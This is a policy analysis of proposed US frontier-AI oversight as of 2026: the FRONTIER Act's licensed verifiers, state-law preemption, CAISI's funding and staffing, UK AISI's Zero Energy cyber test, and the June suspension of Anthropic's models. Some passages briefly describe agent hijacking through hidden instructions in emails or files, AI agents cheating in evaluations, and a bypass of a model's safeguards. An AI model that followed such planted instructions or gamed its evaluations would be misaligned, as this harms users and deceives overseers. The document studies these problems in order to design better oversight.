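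A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for not hiring a verifier, refusing it access or missing one of these deadlines, but ignoring the verifier's advice is not a listed violation. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, and those rules might close the gap. Bullock found a similar gap in the June draft and warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general wording. Until such rules exist and survive a legal challenge, the developer in the example could publish the criticism and keep selling the model.

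That changes if the verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it must report to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days. A final order could follow, lasting 90 days and renewable each time with new written findings. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the suspension, and could challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

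Much would depend on the meaning of "imminent", as it did in Anthropic's draft bill. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. The Secretary could argue that the risk must be present but the disaster need not be close, though a court might disagree.

No other federal official, including the President, could use another route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. So in a repeat of the Fable 5 dispute, a company would have a right to a hearing if the government relied on that ground. But the decision would rest with a single cabinet member, the Secretary of Commerce. According to Bullock, the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

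King identifies two further gaps. A company that spends far more than $10 billion but has little revenue would not need a verifier, because the top tier requires both high spending and high revenue. The Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but cannot lower it as training becomes more efficient.

### The dispute over state laws

Both versions would override some state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national framework, under which companies would no longer have to satisfy different or even contradictory state rules. Republican support also depended on preemption. Obernolte had long wanted it, and Trahan accepted it in return for federal oversight.

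Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's June version would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it.

Commentators disagreed about what the phrase covered. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have left existing laws such as Illinois's S.B. 315 in place. Bullock thought courts would look at a law's effect, not its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By that reasoning, the draft would have blocked the frontier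 laws of California, New York and Illinois, parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child abuse material, and any stronger laws that states might pass before 2030. Bullock concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good, although he considered its federal rules the best yet proposed.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws. This satisfied some critics. King quotes Bullock as calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

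The narrower override also has problems. It has no three-year limit, and it is unclear whether it covers existing laws. It stops states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", which King takes to mean new state rules. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names S.B. 53, RAISE and S.B. 315 as the kind of law the override is aimed at.

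If the summary is right, there could be a period with neither state nor federal rules. The bill sets no starting date for overriding state rules, so the override would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish a framework. The largest would also have to hire a verifier, but not until at least a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If an unfunded office never licensed one, that duty would never begin. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement had started. Winter and Bullock similarly recommend deciding on the federal rule first and overriding only the state laws it replaces. They add that only 27 federal bills became law in 2023, so a mistake could last a long time.

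The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In August, a commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that the fight over state laws could sink legislation the country needed.

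### An auditor that its client can replace

Illinois's audit law lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to give their clients the least trouble. King is more optimistic about competition under the FRONTIER Act, since no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer in a hurry may also see a thorough verifier as slow.

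Several of the bill's rules are meant to prevent leniency:

- Verifiers must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry.
- A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.
- The government receives each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer has no official opportunity to soften it first.
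- The lead assessor must sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing important.
- The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on whether verifiers are independent.

These rules are stronger than the White House accord of September, under which companies simply hire an auditor. But the bill does not stop a developer from replacing a verifier after a harsh report. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might enter the market, since one disaster could bankrupt them. However, the immunity also removes a reason for verifiers to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main one.

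A simple example shows how strong that threat has to be. Suppose a verifier has one client, which has a 40% chance of leaving after a harsh report. A lenient report keeps the client but puts the verifier's licence at risk, so honesty is in the verifier's financial interest only if the chance of losing the licence is above 40%. If the verifier has four equally valuable clients, a harsh report still puts only one of them at risk, but losing the licence would mean losing all four, so the threshold falls to 10%. With only about five developers needing verifiers, most verifiers would have one or two clients, so the government would have to catch lenient ones quite often.

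Changing who chooses and pays auditors may work better than threatening them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such a change in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

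Repeat checks would probably be less effective for AI verifiers, because the adequacy of a company's safeguards is harder to measure a second time than pollution is. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them centrally do not depend on precise measurement. Anthropic suggested in its June framework that the best evaluators be assigned at random when the stakes are high, but the FRONTIER Act does not require random assignment.

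### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator on which Amodei modelled his proposal for AI, lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying new designs on its behalf. At Boeing, the unit that did this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of only about 45 people supervised them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

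The Transportation Department's inspector general traced the delegation in a June 2020 report. Boeing divided the certification work into plans, and the FAA delegated 28 of 87 to the company early on and 79 of 91 by November 2016. That year Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal surface, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The company did not send the FAA's certification engineers documents explaining the change. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, conducted by aviation authorities from several countries, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

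The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. The report also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf reported perceiving possible undue pressure.

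A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be in a better position than those employees because it would work for a separate firm and report directly to the government. It would face pressure from a client instead of a boss. The bill also addresses late changes like the one that made MCAS so dangerous. A verifier must tell the government within seven days if it decides that new information or a change to a model has invalidated an earlier finding. But the developer has to provide information only when the verifier asks, and a verifier cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. Requiring developers to tell the verifier about important changes would fix this.

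More information alone would not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had the authority to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Congress still kept the delegation system. In December 2020 it passed a law that required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and banned companies from interfering with their work. An office of 45 people could not have certified an airliner alone, but it could have insisted on examining the most safety-critical parts itself if it had known which they were.

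### Whether the government could test the models itself

Hadfield argues in the Washington Examiner that Congress should not simply pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". Testers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot tell when they have done enough to call it safe. Much of the best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A law requiring companies to use verifiers would draw investment and skilled people into the field. Private firms can also pay more and hire faster than a government agency.

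But private verifiers do not have the missing tests either. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether each applicant's methods were adequate, which takes much of the same expertise as designing them. With licensing, the government needs fewer experts, but it still needs some very good ones.

The small number of developers also weakens the case for a market. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies". Five developers would produce at least ten verification reports a year. The government could plausibly assign a permanent team to each company, as UK AISI already tests frontier models with public employees. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is more direct than licensing because it would require developers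 to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

Testing the models of just five companies could still take a lot of work, because a single model may require specialists in biology, hacking and loss of control, and developers often release new versions. A mixed system looks more promising than relying only on government testers or only on private verifiers. The government could charge developers a fee, use the money to pay private verifiers, and decide which verifier examines which company. It could also employ enough testers to repeat part of the verifiers' work. The FRONTIER Act already allows fees for the register and repeat assessments, so Congress would not have to redesign the Act.

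This would stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers, but it would give the choice to an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. An administration could then use that choice to punish one company or favour another. Random assignment would limit that danger if the pool contained enough good verifiers.

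## Do governments have the staff, money and access to judge frontier models?

Binding tests, if-then rules and licensed verifiers all depend on government employees who can tell a thorough test of a frontier model from a superficial one. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has 20 to 30 people in its main testing office. Britain has several times as many, and an evaluation they published in December 2026 shows how much a well-staffed public body can find out. But in both countries, testers get access to a model only if its developer agrees.

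### What CAISI can afford

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The rest came from a federal technology fund's $10 million loan, which was spread over 2025 and 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the regular allocation was still $10 million a year in November. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

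The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. It multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale, by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most about 43 people if it were spent only on staff. The institute also adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then a further 10% for contractors and 8% for computing power. With those additions, $15 million pays for about 33 people, including support staff. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports 20 to 30 full-time employees, which fits that estimate.

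To estimate what CAISI needs, the Institute for Progress listed the tasks that the administration had given it, mainly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It worked out the people, computing power and other spending that each task would require, talked to members of leading evaluation organisations, and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. The full list came to four groups of work:

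- bringing experts on frontier AI into government, at $3.5 million a year
- developing tests and standards, at $24.6 million
- monitoring the field and running the tests, at $13.7 million
- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, at $10.2 million

These add up to $52 million. Leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing power bring the total to as much as $84 million for what the think tank calls an "equipped" centre. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests for the main risks and write baseline standards, but would drop many secondary tasks.

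Congress and the administration have discussed several figures in between. The president requested $27 million for 2027, with an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing and for assessing Chinese models. Officials wrote the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would allow only $20 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the amount is limited because a procedural rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

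The table converts these budgets into people, using the Institute for Progress's costs.

| Annual budget | Amount | Staff, if it paid for nothing else | Staff, after overheads, contractors and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular appropriation, 2026 | $10 million | 29 | 22 |
| Appropriation and loan, 2026 | $15 million | 43 | 33 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 57 | 44 |
| "Limited" centre | $26 million | 74 | 57 |
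| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 77 | 59 |
| "Equipped" centre | $84 million | 240 | 185 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | 286 | 220 |

The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so without new money CAISI could afford fewer people in 2027 than in 2026.

The $84 million estimate comes from an organisation that wants CAISI to grow, and it depends on which tasks are included. If the centre only tested models, most of the $10.2 million for standards and outreach could be cut. But other estimates are similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, based on figures from mid-2025, proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $67 million to $155 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, recommends $50 million to $100 million. These groups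 disagree about much of AI policy, so their agreement that CAISI needs several times its present budget is some evidence that it does.

One assumption behind the $84 million looks too optimistic. The Institute for Progress expects most tests to last many years before they need major updates, so engineers could build them early and then move on to running them. But UK AISI's hardest hacking test took five months to build, and a model beat it the first time UK AISI used it.

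CAISI is also short of senior staff. It had no permanent director in November, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Those three officials make up at least a tenth of its staff of 20 to 30.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, Transformer found. It therefore has nearly twice as much money per employee, which leaves more for computing power, contractors and research grants. The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That sum is more than ten times CAISI's 2026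 budget, although the annual difference depends on how many years the money covers.

The institute has hired people who have worked at frontier companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. The two bodies differ mainly in how many such people they have and what their budgets allow them to do.

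The findings that developers credit to each body are a rough measure of its results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This probably understates CAISI's work, because its agreements with developers provide for confidential sharing of results, and since June the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

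CAISI's earlier public work was technically serious. A presentation by NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes a simulated office system that CAISI built to study "agent hijacking". In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or file for an AI agent to find and follow. CAISI filled the system with thousands of realistic files written by language models. Its staff also built a system to measure how much effort it takes to break a model's defences. They found that standard security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against an attacker who adapts.

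The two bodies differ less in access than in money. By March 2026, CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers that gave it privileged access to models before and after release. Developers also waived their terms of service so that testers could try to defeat the safeguards. Two more developers had signed by June. But this access did not extend to the whole government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and other critical systems, still could not use Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress.

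UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. Transformer argues that it has more influence within its own government than CAISI does, because it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and because Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the US government forced the model offline in June, but the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

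### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over general-purpose models that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. Its staffing is harder to compare with theirs because it does several jobs. When the Commission organised the office in May 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators. By 2025 it reported more than 125 staff.

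The office began with one unit for AI safety, one for regulation and compliance, and three that promoted research, innovation and beneficial uses of AI. If 125 people were divided equally among these five units, the safety unit would have 25, about as many as CAISI. Members of the European Parliament have complained that the office has too few people, especially technical experts, to enforce the AI Act properly.

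The Commission has tried to fill part of the gap with contractors. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help assessing risks from general-purpose models, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can provide skills quickly, but officials still need enough expertise of their own to specify the tests, recognise poor work and defend the results if a developer disputes them in court.

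### The December 2026 cyber evaluation

UK AISI's test of OpenAI's newest models is the best recent example of what public testers can achieve. The institute measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. Testers then needed a harder test, because one that models can already pass cannot measure further improvement.

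The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with much stronger security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find, so a model had to find a way in that the builders did not know about.

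| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

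Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. But the results are weaker evidence about other networks, which may have different weaknesses or better protection.

The test conditions also differed from real use. OpenAI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). No security team was watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Turning the safeguards off was sensible because testers wanted to know what someone could do with a stolen model or after defeating its protections. But the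 evaluation therefore measured the models' capability and not how well OpenAI's safeguards would contain it, and a regulator deciding on release would need to know both.

The result also shows that a test can miss a dangerous capability if it ends too soon. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes took 42.6 hours or longer, so the institute would have recorded them as failures if it had stopped every run after 24 hours. UK AISI had already warned in July that cheap evaluations may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

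In this case, building the test was probably most of the expense. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in model usage, based on the median cost per run. Five engineers working for five months would cost around $730,000 at the rate used for CAISI. Two models have now beaten the range every time, so the institute will have to build another one to measure further progress in attack capabilities.

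### Limits that a larger budget does not remove

Federal law caps salaries, however large an agency's budget is. Standard federal salaries stop at $195,200 and the senior executive scale at $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. A recruit from a frontier company may also have to sell their shares in it to avoid a conflict of interest. Some experts join a government anyway, as Leung, Irving and Christiano did. An agency can recruit a few dozen people who care about the mission, but staffing an office of 185 that way would be harder.

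CAISI and UK AISI rely on developers to provide a model, remove its safeguards and explain how to get the best performance from it. Zero Energy had tested only OpenAI's models by December, although the AI Security Institute expects to test other companies' models. A developer that disliked a finding could offer less help next time, so public testers may hesitate to publish criticism even if nobody tells them not to.

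Some tests require the model's weights, and a government that held them would become a target for foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists cites other researchers' suggestion that testing would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, far fewer than training uses, but adds that the facility housing them would have to withstand attacks by other states. It estimates that setting up its proposed enlarged centre would cost $155 million to $275 million, and warns that secure computing takes a long time to build. Until that computing is available, officials must do much of their testing on developers' systems.

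Governments also depend on the companies for other resources. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British laboratory on biological threats, and that the government is investing £100 million. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, which examines both companies' models, but the arrangement gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with the two companies.

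**Secrecy about internal models.** Testers cannot ask for access to a model they do not know exists. Because of competition, developers keep secret much of what they know about their newest systems, and the Institute for Progress describes their briefings to policymakers as infrequent and "sanitized". A larger government staff could ask better questions, but companies would still decide how to answer. Secrecy matters most for loss of control and for AI that speeds up AI research, since both can cause harm before a model is ready for release. Whistleblowers, embedded evaluators and a law requiring companies to report internal use could help.

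**Short test windows.** UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it, and published its report on 1 December. Four days were enough because the range was ready and the model did so well. Building the range would have taken longer, as would a trial with hundreds of volunteers to see whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Four days may also be too few when the result is less clear, because testers have to try different tools and instructions to bring out a model's full ability, then read long records of its work to see whether a flaw in the test caused any failures.

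More computing power lets testers finish sooner by running many attempts at once, but it does not help them invent a test for an ability they did not expect. Earlier access would give them more time, as would permission to keep testing after release, which CAISI's agreements already include.

### A deadline that favours the developer

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the centre had enough expertise and staff. But if CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked people, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan concludes that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them.

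If CAISI had three teams, and each needed the full 30 days allowed by law to evaluate a model, it could complete 36 evaluations a year. Five developers with four major releases each would need only 20. But rival companies often release models close together. If all five submitted one in the same month, CAISI could examine only three, and the other two would reach the public untested. Testers who could recognise 70% of the dangerous models they examined would then recognise only 42% of the dangerous models released that month.

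The rule could also encourage a developer that expected a bad result to submit its model when CAISI was busy, or to take two weeks to answer a technical question. Congress could prevent the second tactic by pausing the deadline whenever testers were waiting for the company. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. In the example, one 30-day extension would give CAISI enough time to test the remaining two models.

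OpenAI has a reasonable concern about the opposite rule, under which no model could be released until CAISI had finished evaluating it. An administration could block a company by leaving the centre understaffed or telling it to work slowly. Developers would also be held up if Congress failed to fund the centre. An extension with a fixed end limits both problems. During the extension, a developer could also release the model to a small group of customers, earning some revenue while still being able to withdraw the model.

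CAISI could not block a release under this framework, so its influence would come mainly from the requirement that the developer publish the findings and its own response. A missed deadline would therefore deprive the public of the framework's main benefit, an independent account of the model before people start using it.

Khan also points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies, which have most of the relevant knowledge. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their help but argues that it should publish the methods, have others validate them, and make the final decision on their content. Otherwise, the government could judge the companies by a standard they chose themselves.

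### Possible remedies

**Fees on developers.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how fees can pay for expert review. Before 1992, decisions on new drugs often took two years or more. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies and spend the money on reviewers, in return for commitments to decide faster. An application with clinical data now costs a company more than $4 million, and the agency aims to decide most standard applications in about ten months. A drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its target, whereas under OpenAI's proposal a late review would not keep a model off the market.

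Frontier developers could easily afford such a system. Divided among five companies, the $84 million for an equipped CAISI comes to $16.8 million each, which is less than 0.2% of annual spending for a company that puts $10 billion a year into AI development. Basing the fee on each company's spending would avoid a heavy charge on smaller firms. The money would also grow with the industry and depend less on annual budget disputes in Congress.

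*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its deadlines with those it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had more than five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate is imprecise, and FDA officials disputed the data. Still, the study suggests that fees tied to speed can put pressure on the quality of reviews.

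Relying on company fees would be riskier for CAISI than it is for the FDA. The FDA collects fees from a large industry, but each of five frontier developers might provide a fifth of CAISI's income. Congress could reduce their influence by setting the fee formula in law, so that companies can't negotiate it, and by requiring them to pay whatever the testers find.

**Special pay scales.** Fees would not help CAISI compete for staff unless Congress also relaxed the salary limits. Congress did this for the FDA in 2016, allowing it to pay some scientific staff up to the president's salary of $400,000. Raising 30 senior testers from $195,200 to that level would cost about $6 million a year in salaries, well under half of the increase the administration requested for 2027. These salaries would still be lower than the best industry offers, but they would narrow the gap for people who already want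 to do public work.

OpenAI proposes hiring powers like those Congress created for its semiconductor programme. Khan replies that these powers make hiring faster but do not close the pay gap. The America First Policy Institute suggests a new authority that would let an agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual rules on procedure and pay. Twenty such hires would make a large difference to an office as small as CAISI.

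Agencies can already borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. The administration has also created the US Tech Force, which plans to place 1,000 people at a time in technical government jobs for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so there is no general shortage of people willing to serve, though far fewer of them will have tested a frontier model.

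Temporary staff bring current knowledge of a field whose methods change within months. But building a test like Zero Energy would take a fifth to two-fifths of a secondment, and the person would leave before the next generation of tests. Permanent staff therefore need to lead the work. Secondments from frontier companies also create conflicts of interest, since an employee might examine a rival's model or judge a former manager's work. Khan recommends recusal rules, barriers against such conflicts, and waiting periods before people move between CAISI and the companies. These rules make the jobs less attractive, so the government would have to balance them against its need for recruits.

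**AI-assisted testing.** AI could save small teams a lot of work. Models can write test material, as they did for CAISI's simulated office, and search for attacks on other models. They can also read thousands of pages of test records and pick out passages for a person to check. OpenAI's framework briefly mentions using AI for assessments.

AI tools would help most with tasks where testers can check the answer. If a tool finds a way around a safeguard, a person can repeat the attack and see whether it works. Testers learn much less when the tool finds nothing, because it may have missed a flaw. A model that grades another may also make the same mistakes, especially if the same company built both. CAISI has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and a tool that marked such cheating as success would make the results look more reliable than they were.

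Testers could reduce these risks by using models from several developers, planting known faults to see how many the tools find, and having people read a random sample of the records. If a tool found 45 of 50 planted faults, testers would have some basis for trusting it to find similar ones. They would still need experienced colleagues to think of dangerous behaviour that the planted faults didn't cover.

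## Would governments use power over AI models well?

Skilled testers are of little use if officials ignore their findings, or if an administration uses its power to favour one company over another. The clearest evidence about this danger comes from the United States in 2026. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline, and the White House then delayed an OpenAI model. In the same few months, the administration replaced the head of CAISI, its testing centre, and stopped it from publishing assessments of American models.

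### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the general public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending software. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

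Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around them that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, recount that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

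The government acted on 12 June (times are Eastern):

- At about 1 p.m., officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.
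- By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had withdrawn both models for everyone, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and imposed the controls reluctantly after Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same flaws. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known the release date and had not objected.

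The public technical evidence so far favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could reproduce the report's single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic has a stake in the results of these tests, but the government has not published any evidence against them.

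Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan cite *Washington Post* reporting that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. In his letter, Lutnick also cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

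Anthropic's engineers spent the next two weeks working with officials. They trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

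According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of that verdict. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the ban achieved little relative to the disruption it caused. Strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing, but closing this one did not obviously require cutting off every user.

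The government showed that it could act fast, since barely a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown. That speed would matter a great deal if a model really were helping attackers break into power stations. But officials had no published standard for deciding whether this weakness was serious enough to justify a shutdown, and no set procedure for checking the claim before acting.

### The legal theory and its critics

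Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

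The regulations also contain a "deemed export" rule, under which an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the framework plausible on its face. It fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But users never receive the weights, only answers from Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would affect some of Anthropic's employees and hardly any of its customers.

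To cut off customers, the government would have to argue that using a model amounts to receiving its technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier positions. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

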